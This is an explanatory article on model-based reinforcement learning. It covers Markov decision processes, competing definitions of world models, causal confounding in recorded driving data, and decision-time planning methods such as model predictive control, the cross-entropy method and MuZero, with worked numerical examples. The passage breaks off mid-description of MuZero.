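# Agents, world models and planning in model-based learning

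## What are a policy, a world model and a plan?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which systems learn what to do by acting. The agent is the system that selects actions in pursuit of a goal or a reward, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent observes the situation and acts. The environment then changes and returns a number, the reward, that measures how well the agent is doing. Nobody labels the right action in advance, so the agent has to find good behaviour by trial and error. The reward that matters can come very late. In chess it comes at the end of the game, when it is not obvious which of forty moves deserves the credit.

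An agent can cope with this by storing which actions have worked well in which situations. It can also learn a *world model*, an approximation of how the environment changes in response to actions. Given a situation and an action, a world model predicts the likely next situation, but it does not rank actions. The agent can use the model for *planning*, which means choosing or improving actions by predicting and comparing their consequences. A *plan* is the resulting course of action. The agent's *policy* is the rule that maps what it has observed to an action, however it acquired that rule.

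### The Markov decision process

Most of the theory starts from one mathematical object, the Markov decision process. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, define it by five ingredients:

- a set of states, the situations the environment can be in;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state s′ given the present state s and the action a;
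- a reward function R(s, a), the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

A transition function is Markov if, given the present state and action, earlier states and actions make no difference to what comes next (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996, *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*). This condition is less strict than it sounds, because whoever sets up the problem decides what the state includes. A thrown ball's position alone does not determine where it will be a moment later, but its position and velocity together very nearly do. In the worst case, as Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, one can expand the state to include the entire past. How much to include is a practical matter. Gammelli and colleagues suggest that position, orientation and velocity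 may be enough for a car in city traffic, while the state for a racing car may also need to include the mechanics of the engine, tyres and suspension.

The agent's task is to collect reward over the long run. Its *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

Murphy calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach it sooner. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends. One can read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. With γ = 0.95, the agent can then expect about 20 steps, or two seconds if each step takes a tenth of a second.

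### Policies and their value

A policy, usually written π, may be deterministic, with one action for each state, or assign probabilities to several actions. The definition doesn't restrict how a policy chooses actions. Gammelli and colleagues allow anything from a lookup table to a procedure that runs an explicit search for each decision, so an agent that plans also has a policy.

Comparing policies requires an estimate of how good each one is, which a *value function* provides. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy from there on. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Both depend on the policy, much as a strong chess player is more likely than a weak one to win from the same position.

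Values in neighbouring states constrain one another, and the Bellman equation expresses the constraint. For a deterministic policy, with a = π(s) and the sum running over all possible next states, it reads:

V(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The value of a state equals the reward the agent collects now plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Suppose an agent in a corridor earns 10 points for leaving the last cell and nothing before that, with γ = 0.9. The last cell has a value of 10, the cell before it 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the cell before that 8.1. Because each cell's value includes the discounted later reward, the agent can judge a single step without playing on to the end.

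For the best possible policy the equation holds with the best action in place of whatever action π happens to pick:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

An agent that already has the transition and reward functions can solve this by calculation alone. It starts with arbitrary values, applies the equation to every state, and repeats until the values stop changing. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that learning reduces to planning when the model is known. The procedure is a form of dynamic programming, which Gammelli and colleagues describe as limited because it needs the complete model and because its computation grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions.

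### Learning with and without a model

The transition function is usually unknown. The agent can then use its experience to build a transition model and derive a policy from it, which is called *model-based* learning. In *model-free* learning, it learns a policy or a value function directly from experience. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) makes the same distinction.

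It may not be obvious how anything can learn values without a model, given that the Bellman equation has P in the middle of it. One answer is temporal-difference learning. After each real step the agent compares the value it had stored for the old state with the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the state it reached, and moves the stored value a fraction α of the way towards the second figure:

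V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

This is the Bellman equation with one real outcome in place of the average over possible outcomes. The environment samples that outcome, so P drops out. But with state values alone, the agent still has to predict where each action leads before it can pick one. With action values it only has to take the action with the largest Q, which is why so many model-free methods learn Q rather than V.

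A small example shows what the agent gives up by doing this. From a starting point, action A leads to room X with probability 0.8 and to room Y with probability 0.2. Action B leads to X with probability 0.1 and to Y with probability 0.9. One of the rooms holds 10 points, and the episode ends there.

| Action | Chance of X | Chance of Y | Value with the points in X | Value with the points in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
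| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 9 |

Suppose two agents learn while the points are in X, and both come to prefer A. The model-free agent has stored two numbers, 8 for A and 1 for B. The model-based agent has stored the four probabilities and, separately, the fact that X gives 10 points. Someone then moves the points to Y and tells both agents. The model-based agent updates its record of how many points each room gives, recalculates the values as 0.2 × 10 = 2 for A and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for B, and switches to B on its next move. The model-free agent can't use the information, because each of its numbers combines where an action leads with how many points the rooms give, and it has stored nothing that would let it separate the two. It has to act, collect the new rewards and correct its numbers.

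How long that takes depends on how the agent updates its estimates and chooses its actions. Suppose it moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards each reward it receives. If it alternates between the two actions, it needs on average seven tries of each before its estimate for B overtakes its estimate for A (about 5.2 against 4.9). An agent that always takes the action with the higher estimate can get stuck on A. Its estimate for A drifts down towards 2, but its estimate for B stays at 1 because it never tries B. It escapes only if a run of bad luck pushes its estimate for A below 1, or if it has a rule for trying other actions now and then. Every reinforcement learner faces some version of this trade-off between exploring and exploiting what already works.

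This example favors the use of a model because the agent's probabilities were right and only the reward changed. If someone had instead rerouted the corridors so that A led mostly to Y, the stored probabilities would have been as outdated as the stored values. Models of real systems are also hard to learn, and Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) note in *General agents contain world models* that a model-based agent can perform only as well as the accuracy of its model allows.

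### When the agent sees only part of the state

In the two-room example, the agent could always see the full state, but few real agents can. Murphy gives the example of a maze in which the agent sees only what is in front of it. It may see the same view of a door from a dozen places, and each may require a different action. Researchers call this setting a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent needs some form of memory because the latest observation is not enough to choose well.

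The agent could keep the full record of its observations and actions, but the record grows without end. Instead, it can keep a *belief state*, which gives a probability for each state the environment might be in, given the record so far. The agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as new observations arrive. A belief state contains all the information the best policy needs. Computing the exact belief state and the best policy is infeasible in all but small problems, so practical systems use a compact internal state that approximates the belief state. In one common scheme, the agent predicts its next internal state from the current one and the action it has just taken, then corrects the prediction using what it observes. The prediction step is a simple world model, although the agent uses it to keep track of the current state and need not plan with it.

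### Goals, and how the three parts determine one another

The agents so far each had one reward to pursue. A *goal-conditioned policy* takes the goal as an additional input, so the same policy can serve many goals. In the simplest version, as Murphy describes it, the reward is 1 when the agent reaches the goal state and 0 otherwise, and the policy π(a | s, g) depends on both the state s and the goal g. The goal varies but the environment's dynamics stay the same, which distinguishes this case from learning several tasks with different dynamics.

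When such a policy is trained on both goals in the two-room world, it returns A for "reach X" and B for "reach Y". It switches as fast as the model-based agent did, although no component of it stores a probability. This makes the line between model-free and model-based learning look less sharp than the two rooms first suggested. Richens and colleagues offer a way to think about this by relating model, goal and policy in a triangle, where any two are evidence about the third.

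- **Model and goal give a policy.** This is planning. The probabilities in the table, together with 10 points in X, yield action A.
- **Model and policy give a goal.** This is inverse reinforcement learning. An observer who has the table and watches a competent agent choose A can infer that the agent is after X. The inference has limits. A beats B whenever X pays more than Y, by any margin, so the choice reveals which room pays more and leaves open how much more.
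- **Policy and goals give a model.** This is model recovery. An observer who has never seen the table, but can set the agent's goal, asks for X and sees A. If the agent is any good, A must be likelier than B to lead to X.

A single choice of this last kind shows only how two actions compare, but Richens and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an agent's choices across a rich enough set of goals determine the transition probabilities to within a bounded error.

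### Where the ideas came from

The idea that a mind works by running a model predates the field. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the British psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism may carry a small-scale model of the outside world and of its own possible actions, try out alternatives in it, and so prepare for situations before they arise. Early mobile robots, such as Shakey at the research institute SRI in the late 1960s, had a similar design, and engineers supplied the machinery for building the model. In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that the model should itself be learned. Recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next, would predict future observations, and an agent would train on the predictions. Dyna followed in 1991, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) singles it out as an influential early model-based method. In 2018, David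 Ha and Schmidhuber revived the 1990 proposal under the title "world models".

The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, drew the opposite lesson from Shakey and its contemporaries. Those robots sensed the world, built a model of it, and planned inside the model as if the world would not change in the meantime. They were painfully slow even in surroundings that engineers had simplified for them, and most of the computing time went into perception and model-building. One of them, the Stanford Cart, was confused by shadows that moved over the course of an afternoon. Brooks's own first robot, Allen, read its sonar continuously instead of relying on a stored map. By his account it did better than the Cart on comparable tasks, with much less computation. His slogan was "The world is its own best model." He rejected a complete, central representation of the environment,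 but his robots could hold some internal state, and Allen had a layer that picked a place to head for. He expected the approach to extend to human intelligence, though he regarded this as an empirical question. Richens and colleagues grant that later model-free agents, which cope with a wide range of tasks, have largely supported his view. They also point to mounting evidence that such agents acquire *implicit* world models, meaning information about the environment's dynamics that researchers can recover from a system with no separate model component.

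## What do researchers mean by "world model"?

Brooks argued against central world models, while Richens and colleagues claim that capable agents contain implicit ones. Both can be right, because a robot's policy can contain information about its environment even if the robot has no separate model that it consults before acting.

Many disputes about world models are about definitions. For example, World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) classes a system that turns a text prompt into a video as a renderer, one of three kinds of world model. *Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) excludes such systems because they generate one fixed sequence of frames and offer no way to try a different action. The two sources disagree about whether to call the system a world model, not about what it does. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that groups working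 on video, latent dynamics, objects and language often develop their approaches in relative isolation.

### What the model contains

Researchers use "world model" for knowledge of the current state or knowledge of how actions change it. In chess, these are knowing where the pieces stand and knowing what each move would do. An essay quoted in *AI and World Models* (2026) defines world models as persistent, updatable internal representations of some set of entities, which mostly describes the first kind. The transition function of a Markov decision process describes the second. Evidence for one kind is not evidence for the other. For example, if researchers can read the position of every piece from a network's internal activations, they have shown that it represents the state, but not that it can work out what a move would do.

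A world model can also be explicit or implicit. An explicit model is a component that takes a state and an action and returns a predicted next state, so a planner can query it with many different actions. *Physical AI* (2026) includes this property in its definition of world models as "compact, queryable descriptions of how an environment can change". A planner could not query the goal-conditioned policy from the two-room world in this way, so any model that policy contains is implicit.

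World models also differ in what they predict. Some predict observations, such as the next video frame. A colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and the model has to produce all of them, including the many that describe leaves on a country road. Other models encode each frame as a *latent state*, a compact learned code for the situation, and predict only the next code, which can omit details such as the leaves. *Physical AI* presents this as a trade-off, since models that generate observations retain information for a wider range of later questions. A code trained only for keeping a car in its lane, for example, may omit a child on the pavement.

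### What an action would cause

For planning, the most important distinction is between predicting what usually comes next and predicting what an action would bring about. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) adapts three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy: passive prediction, intervention (what would happen if one took this action) and counterfactual reasoning (what would have happened otherwise). A model does not reach the level of intervention just by receiving the action as an input.

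Suppose a model learns from 1,000 recorded drives. In 100 of them, the driver could see a hazard that the recording does not show.

| Situation | Driver's action | Drives | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Braked | 90 | 18 |
| Hazard | Did not brake | 10 | 8 |
| No hazard | Braked | 10 | 0 |
| No hazard | Did not brake | 890 | 0 |

Of the 100 drives with braking, 18 (18%) ended in a collision, compared with 8 (0.9%) of the 900 without braking. A model that predicts collisions from the driver's action will learn these two rates, and they are correct. When a driver has just braked, 18% is the best estimate for anyone who can't see the road.

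A planner has a different question, which is how many collisions there would be if the car always braked, or never did. Braking leaves a 20% chance of a collision when there is a hazard (18 of 90) and none otherwise. Not braking leaves an 80% chance (8 of 10). Hazards occur in 10% of all drives, so:

P(collision | do(brake)) = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2%

P(collision | do(not brake)) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0 = 8%

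The notation do(brake) marks an action imposed from outside, regardless of what the driver would have chosen. The calculation assumes that the ten hazards at which drivers failed to brake were no worse than the other ninety. It weights each situation by its share of all drives, whereas the 18% figure comes from a group in which nine out of ten drives had a hazard. Drivers brake because of hazards, and hazards cause collisions, so the recordings make braking look dangerous. A planner that relied on them would never brake and would crash on 8% of its drives, compared with 2.6% for the human drivers.

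Recording more drives in the same way would not help, because a million drives would show the same percentages. The designer has to either record the hazard, which makes the calculation above possible, or run an experiment in which a coin flip determines whether the car brakes. With 500 drives in each group, the designer would expect about 10 collisions with braking and 40 without. Even the experiment cannot answer the counterfactual question for a single drive, because nobody can observe whether a car that braked and crashed would also have crashed without braking.

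### Models that take their own actions as evidence

A sequence model, which predicts each item in a series from the earlier ones, can make the same mistake about its own behaviour. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert that leave out the prize's location correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

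Now the model has to choose for itself, and it picks box 1 at random. In its records, box 1 held the prize whenever someone opened it, so the model predicts the prize with certainty. The right probability is still one half. Unlike the expert, the model chose without knowing where the prize was, so its choice is not evidence about the prize. *Shaking the foundations* proposes treating the model's own actions as interventions. The model should update on what the environment returns after an action, but not treat the action itself as evidence.

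A small simulation shows the error's effect over time. For 20 rounds, a model imitated an expert who knew which arm of a slot machine paid best, but the model did not know this itself. When it treated its past choices as evidence about which arm was best, only one of three runs settled on the best arm, and another pulled the same wrong arm in 19 of the 20 rounds. When it treated its past choices as interventions, all three runs chose the best arm in at least eight of the last ten rounds. Three runs each only illustrate the argument, which does not depend on them.

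The braking data give the same result. A model that can't see hazards and samples its actions from the recorded frequencies will brake in 10% of drives. After it brakes, its estimate of the probability of a hazard rises from 10% to 90%, because 90 of the 100 recorded braking drives had one. It also drives badly, because it brakes as often as the human drivers did but at moments unrelated to the hazards. It crashes on 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 8% = 7.4% of its drives.

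Language models are vulnerable to this because their own output becomes part of the text they use to predict the next word. *Shaking the foundations* opens with an imagined fast-food assistant that guesses the menu has cheeseburgers, hears from the customer that it has tacos, and later goes back to cheeseburgers. The problem disappears when the model's observations include everything the expert relied on, and rich observations often come close to this. Otherwise, the remedy is to treat actions as interventions, which requires knowing the causal structure, including what the expert knew.

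### Predicting a future and then an action

Some recent robot controllers, called world-action models, first predict a future (say, a short video of the gripper holding a cup) and then infer the action that goes with it. It sounds as if such a controller plans. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, compares it with behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded actions directly. He proves that when both learn from the same demonstrations, they end up with the same policy. The proof assumes that:

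- both controllers receive the same information when they act;
- both learn from the same recordings, with no experiments added;
- each is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities;
- training finds the best possible fit to the true distribution, so neither limited data nor imperfect optimisation plays a part;
- the world-action model samples its futures in their learned proportions and does not pick out favourable ones.

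The central step is one line of probability, with h for what the controller has observed, y for the future and a for the action:

Σ p(y | h) p(a | h, y) = p(a | h), summing over all futures y

In the braking data, 26 of the 1,000 drives (2.6%) ended in a collision. Drivers had braked in 18 of those 26 drives (69%) and in 82 of the other 974 (8.4%). A world-action model that samples a future and then an action brakes with probability 0.026 × 0.69 + 0.974 × 0.084, or 10%. This is exactly the drivers' rate, so predicting the future first does not change the probability of braking.

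If we dropped the last assumption and had the controller always choose the future without a collision, it would brake in 8.4% of drives, less often than before, and crash slightly more often, in 7.5% of drives. Selecting the action that usually accompanies a good outcome favours the actions people take when nothing is wrong.

What Yu calls world-model policy learning fixes each candidate action in turn, predicts its consequences, and compares the results across actions. The joint probabilities in a perfect world-action model can also support this comparison, but only if every candidate action occurs in the data and no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. The unrecorded hazard violates the second condition. Even when both conditions hold, the controller has to use the probabilities differently, because its ordinary procedure averages over the futures and reproduces the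 demonstrators' behaviour.

Yu also gives a case in which no amount of watching reveals the best action. Demonstrators always take an action with a reward of ½ and never try an alternative, whose reward is 1 in one environment and 0 in another. Recordings from the two environments are therefore identical. A learner that copies the demonstrators has a *regret*, or shortfall from the best possible performance, of ½ in the environment where the alternative's reward is 1. The best any purely observational learner can do is choose between the actions at random, which limits its worst-case regret to ¼. A learner that tries the alternative once finds out which environment it is in and has no regret from then on.

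The advantage here comes from the extra trial. A world model trained only on the recordings would lack the same information as the imitators. World-action models can still be useful in practice despite the equivalence, since video provides far more training material than robot demonstrations, and a finite network may learn the same policy more easily by predicting futures. Small errors also add up, so two controllers that differ by 1% at each step can differ by as much as 39% over 50 steps. To tell the cases apart, Yu proposes starting from one state, specifying several actions, and checking the prediction for each.

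### Definitions from 2026

World Labs, which develops models of 3D scenes, sorts systems by what they output. A *renderer* outputs observations as pixels for people to look at. Buildings in a rendered drone shot can look flawless but fall apart when someone tries to drive between them. A *simulator* outputs the state, with geometry and physics that programs can compute on. A *planner* takes an observation and a goal and outputs an action, so it is a goal-conditioned policy in reinforcement learning terms. World Labs treats all three as parts of one loop between agent and environment, and considers the simulator the most consequential.

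*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, objects that this classifies outputs without defining a world model, since one internal model could produce pixels, states or actions depending on the query. It defines a world model as a compressed model of the physical world's state transitions, built with finite computing resources. Such a model should handle every kind of sensor data, cope with data that arrive at different rates, and work from a local view of a larger world. The team puts understanding before prediction, so a model should identify the hidden state and the causes at work, and use its predictions to test and refine that understanding. The formal definition does not mention actions, although the surrounding discussion requires a useful world model to predict how interventions change the environment.

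Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, is broader still. Any learned representation qualifies if it captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. That admits a passive video predictor, and Zhu notes that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world. He also offers a neat way to connect the parts, as different conditional probabilities drawn from one joint distribution over actions and future observations. The table of drives contains all of them:

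- the policy: drivers brake in 10% of drives;
- the forward model: 18% of braking drives end in a collision;
- the inverse model: drivers had braked in 69% of the drives that ended in a collision.

This works well as an account of prediction. For control, the forward figure has to be 2%, which can't be derived from the recorded probabilities. A system can therefore satisfy Zhu's definition and still give a planner the wrong answer. Under the definition in Xing and colleagues, which asks for a simulation of "all actionable possibilities", giving the planner the right answer is the whole purpose of a world model.

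### Three designs and their modules

Yann LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) divides an agent into six modules. A perception module estimates the current state, the world model predicts later states, a cost module scores them, and an actor proposes sequences of actions. A short-term memory keeps track of states, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

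Hu and Shu (2023), in *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models*, treat the world model as one part of a larger "agent model", which also contains a goal, a belief about the current state and a planning procedure. A language model implements these parts. They motivate this design with block-stacking puzzles, where a language model that only lists moves often loses track of where the blocks are and proposes impossible moves. In their design, the language model also predicts the arrangement after each move, so that a planner can compare alternatives. An agent model can include a model of another agent, which can be used to infer what someone is looking for from where they search.

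Xing and colleagues use an encoder, a world model and a critic that evaluates predicted outcomes against a goal. In all three designs, the world model predicts the effects of proposed actions, so a text-to-video system would not fill that role. The column on LeCun follows the account by Xing and colleagues, who criticize his design.

| | LeCun | Hu and Shu | Xing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
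| Main training material | Video, sound and other sensory data | Text, through a pretrained language model | All of these together |
| Form of the state | One continuous vector | A belief, often expressed in language | Continuous and discrete codes at several levels |
| Test of a prediction | Match with the code of the next observation | Not tied to one training method | Match with the next observation itself |
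| Choice of action | Optimises a sequence of actions at each decision | Searches through predicted states | Trains a policy on simulated experience |

LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 110 trillion bytes of visual data, while the text used to train a large language model comes to about 90 trillion. Xing and colleagues reply that video is highly redundant and that text covers things no camera records, such as motives and regret. Both points seem fair, but neither shows how much of either kind of data an agent needs. Xing and colleagues also prove that a discrete code for the state can separate any two bounded inputs that differ by more than a chosen amount, however small, if the code is long enough or its vocabulary is large enough. The proof removes an objection to discrete codes in principle, but it doesn't show that training will find a good one.

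Researchers disagree most sharply about how to test a prediction. LeCun's design encodes the current observation, predicts the next code, and compares it with the code of what actually came next. It never reconstructs the observation, because that would force the model to predict irrelevant detail. The danger is that the encoder could map every image to the same code, which would make predictions perfect but worthless. *PAN* (2025), which describes a system built on the principles of Xing and colleagues, argues that a model that reconstructs observations well must also predict well in the latent space, but not the reverse. This does not answer LeCun's objection about irrelevant detail. There is also evidence that learning without reconstruction can work. In the Substack post *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, animajumdar points to DINO, a system trained in a similar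 way, whose features have given state-of-the-art results in segmentation, depth prediction and object detection. The post leaves open whether the same holds for controlling robots. The Shanghai team takes a position in between, arguing that exact pixels should not be the goal but that failed reconstructions reveal what a code has lost.

LeCun favours choosing actions by model-predictive control, in which the agent uses its model to optimise a sequence of actions each time it has to decide. He objects to reinforcement learning because it needs too many trials. Xing and colleagues would run the trials inside the world model, where a crash uses up only computing time. This answers the objection to the extent that the model is accurate, and the policy trained this way can then act without simulating anything when it makes a decision.

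## How does an agent use a model at the moment of choice?

In LeCun's design, the agent runs the world model each time it has to act, whereas Xing and colleagues run the model beforehand to train a policy. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) calls the first approach *decision-time planning* and the second *background planning*.

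### Model predictive control

The classic method is *model predictive control*. At each decision the agent:

1. takes its latest observation as the starting state;
2. uses the model to search for a sequence of actions with a low predicted cost over a fixed number of steps, called the *horizon*;
3. executes the first action of that sequence, or the first few;
4. observes where it has ended up and plans again from there.

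The cost is a number that is lower for better outcomes, so it can simply be the reward with its sign reversed.

The agent works out a whole sequence of actions, then discards most of it and replans, because its model is never quite right. Suppose a robot arm has to move 100 cm but covers only 80% of any distance it is told to move, and its model leaves this out. With a single plan, it stops 20 cm short. If it checks its position and replans, it covers 16 of the remaining 20 cm, and a third plan leaves it 0.8 cm short. Replanning brings the arm close to its target even though the model is as wrong as it was at the start.

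An agent that replans must still choose how far ahead to look. According to *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), a longer horizon lets the agent foresee more but takes more computation, and errors accumulate because each prediction starts from the previous one. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with the horizon. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps and ten billion sequences of ten.

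### Finding a good sequence

A robot's actions are usually continuous quantities, such as distances and angles, so it can't list all the sequences even for one step. The *cross-entropy method* samples them instead:

1. Draw a set of candidate plans from a normal distribution.
2. Run each candidate through the model and compute its cost.
3. Keep the cheapest few, the *elites*.
4. Set the mean and variance of the distribution to those of the elites.
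5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, then return the mean as the plan.

Suppose a plan is a single number a, with cost (a − 3)². The agent doesn't know this formula and can only use the model to predict the cost of particular actions. It samples −1, 0, 1, 2 and 4, and the model returns costs of 16, 9, 4, 1 and 1. The two best are 2 and 4, so the next round samples around a mean of 3, with a standard deviation of 1. By luck, one round centred the search on the best action, although no candidate had hit it. If the last sample had been 2.5 instead of 4, the two best would have been 2 and 2.5, giving the next round a mean of 2.25 and a standard deviation of only 0.25. The best action would then have been three standard deviations from the mean. With so few samples the search can narrow too early, which is why real planners draw hundreds.

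Averaging the elites can also produce a bad plan. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and the elites contain equal numbers of both, the average plan steers the robot into the obstacle. Later rounds usually favour one side, but Maes and colleagues point out that the method is not guaranteed to find the best plan overall and gets harder to use as the number of action variables grows.

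When the model is a neural network, the agent can also compute the slope of the predicted cost with respect to each action and change the actions in the direction that lowers the cost. In the example, the slope at a = 0 is −6. With a step size of 0.1, the action moves to 0.6, then to 1.08, and reaches about 2.7 after ten steps. Each step needs one forward and one backward pass through the model, instead of predictions for a whole batch of candidates. But the local slope may be useless. If a planned push misses an object altogether, a slightly different push also misses, so the slope doesn't show where the object is.

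Maes and colleagues compared the cross-entropy method with gradient-based search on Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. With their own model, the cross-entropy method succeeded in 96% of attempts, compared with 84% for Adam, a gradient method that adapts its step sizes, and 26% for plain gradient descent. With PLDM, an earlier latent model, Adam (80%) did about as well as the cross-entropy method (78%). So the best search method depends partly on the model.

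### Planning towards a picture

All of this presupposes a cost. PlaNet, a system from 2018, learned to predict rewards in a latent space and planned to collect them, which ties the planner to tasks that come with rewards. DINO-WM, from 2024, removed this requirement. Its user supplies a picture of the desired outcome. An image encoder that other researchers had already trained, DINOv2, turns the picture into a code, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted final code is close to it. With ẑ for the predicted code after H steps and z_goal for the code of the picture, a typical cost is:

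cost = ‖ẑ_H − z_goal‖²

This is the squared straight-line distance between the two codes. The model can learn from recordings of any behaviour that covers enough of the environment, and nobody has to say what the behaviour was for.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applied the idea to real robot arms. Its encoder first learned from 22 million videos and images. The encoder was then frozen, and a predictor that also takes the robot's actions as input learned from about 62 hours of robot video without rewards or task labels. The planner uses the cross-entropy method, measures distance by summing absolute differences between codes, and executes one action before replanning.

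The predictor estimated distances only roughly. In one reaching task, the correct movement was 10 cm to one side, but the predicted cost was lowest at about 5 cm. A single plan would have taken the arm about halfway. With replanning, the arm came within 4 cm of its goal in all three reaching tasks for which the team plotted the distance.

The team compared the planner with Octo, a policy that also takes a goal image but outputs actions without searching. Neither was trained on data from the two test laboratories. Each result below is an average over 20 trials, ten in each laboratory.

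| Task | Octo: cup | Octo: box | V-JEPA 2: cup | V-JEPA 2: box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the object | 15% | 0% | 65% | 25% |
| Move while holding it | 15% | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Pick it up and place it | 15% | 10% | 80% | 65% |

The gaps are mostly large, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because the two systems also differ in encoders and training data. For picking and placing, in the last row, the planner received three pictures in turn: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. With only the final picture, a planner that looks one or two steps ahead has little reason to fetch the cup first, so the people who supplied the intermediate pictures did the long-range planning. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, because the model has to infer from the image which way the robot's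 axes point.

Maes and colleagues' model, LeWM, is much smaller, with 15 million parameters. It trains on one graphics processor in a few hours and encodes each frame as 192 numbers. Unlike DINO-WM, it trains its own encoder. A second term in its training objective spreads the codes out so that they can't all become identical. On Push-T, the published planner draws 300 candidate sequences of 25 actions per round, keeps 30, and runs up to 30 rounds. The model makes one prediction for each block of five actions.

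The agent then executes all 25 actions before it observes its environment again. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) uses the same schedule. An attempt at Push-T lasts at most 50 actions, so the agent plans no more than twice, and half of the attempt can depend on one set of predictions.

The 96% on Push-T compares with 92% for DINO-WM, which Maes and colleagues re-ran without its usual data on the robot's joints. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2026) reports that the released LeWM model, run with the same solver settings, scored 89% on 50 tasks and 82.5% on 200. The 200-task result is probably the better guide because the sample is larger.

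### When a lower predicted cost is not better

LeWM did worse than both DINO-WM and PLDM on the simplest task, in which a dot has to go through a door into another room. Maes and colleagues could read the dot's position from LeWM's codes as accurately as from PLDM's, so the codes weren't short of information. They suspect that the term that spreads out the codes works poorly in such a simple environment. The distance measure could also be the problem, because a dot pressed against the wall may be very close to a target on the other side, yet have a long way to go through the door. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* argues for measuring distance along the surface on which the codes lie, instead of straight across.

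*When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models* (Chen, 2026) gives an example from Push-T. Chen ran LeWM to the same point in an attempt, then gave it either 4 or 12 rounds to improve its next plan. In one scene, the shorter search chose a plan with a predicted cost of 19.7, and the attempt succeeded. The longer search found a plan with a lower predicted cost, 10.3, but the attempt failed. The block reached its target both times, but after the longer search the pusher was too far from its own target position. This happened in only one of eight scenes, which is too few to show how common the problem is, and Chen can't tell whether the predictions, the distance measure or later decisions were responsible. Still, extra search didn't turn a failure into a success in any of the eight scenes.

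### Using a value function to stop early

V-JEPA 2 needed intermediate pictures because its planner could not see far enough ahead. A learned value function offers another way round this. The planner predicts a few steps in detail and then adds an estimate of everything that comes afterwards:

score = r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V(s_H)

In the corridor from the first section (10 points for leaving the last cell, γ = 0.9), suppose the agent is four cells before the last one and looks two steps ahead. If it counts only rewards, every plan scores 0, so it has no basis for choosing a direction. If it also adds the discounted value of the cell where each plan ends, two steps forward lead to a cell with value 8.1 and score 0.81 × 8.1 = 6.6. One step forward and one back score 5.3, and two steps back score 4.3. The agent therefore moves forward after comparing 4 sequences. Without the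 value function, it would have to look five steps ahead and compare 32 sequences to find the reward.

According to *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a software platform for testing world models, TD-MPC2 handles continuous actions and learns an encoder, a latent dynamics model, a reward predictor, an action-value function and a policy together. To act, it samples action sequences and scores each one by adding the predicted rewards to the learned value at the last predicted state. In LeWM, the distance to a goal image plays much the same role as the learned value, but the designers chose this measure rather than having the agent learn it from returns.

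The value function must be accurate at the states where a short rollout ends. If it overrates a state, the planner will choose actions that lead to it, and looking two steps ahead won't reveal the mistake.

### Tree search with a learned model

The cross-entropy method treats each plan as a whole. In a game with discrete moves, such as chess, many plans begin with the same moves, so it makes sense to reuse what the search has learned about those moves. *Monte Carlo tree search* does this by building a tree of possible futures and extending it where the results look promising.

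MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, developed at DeepMind, combines this search with a model that it learns from play. It has three parts:

- an encoder, which turns the observations so far into a hidden state;
- a dynamics function, which takes a hidden state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state;
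- a prediction function, which takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each action and a value.

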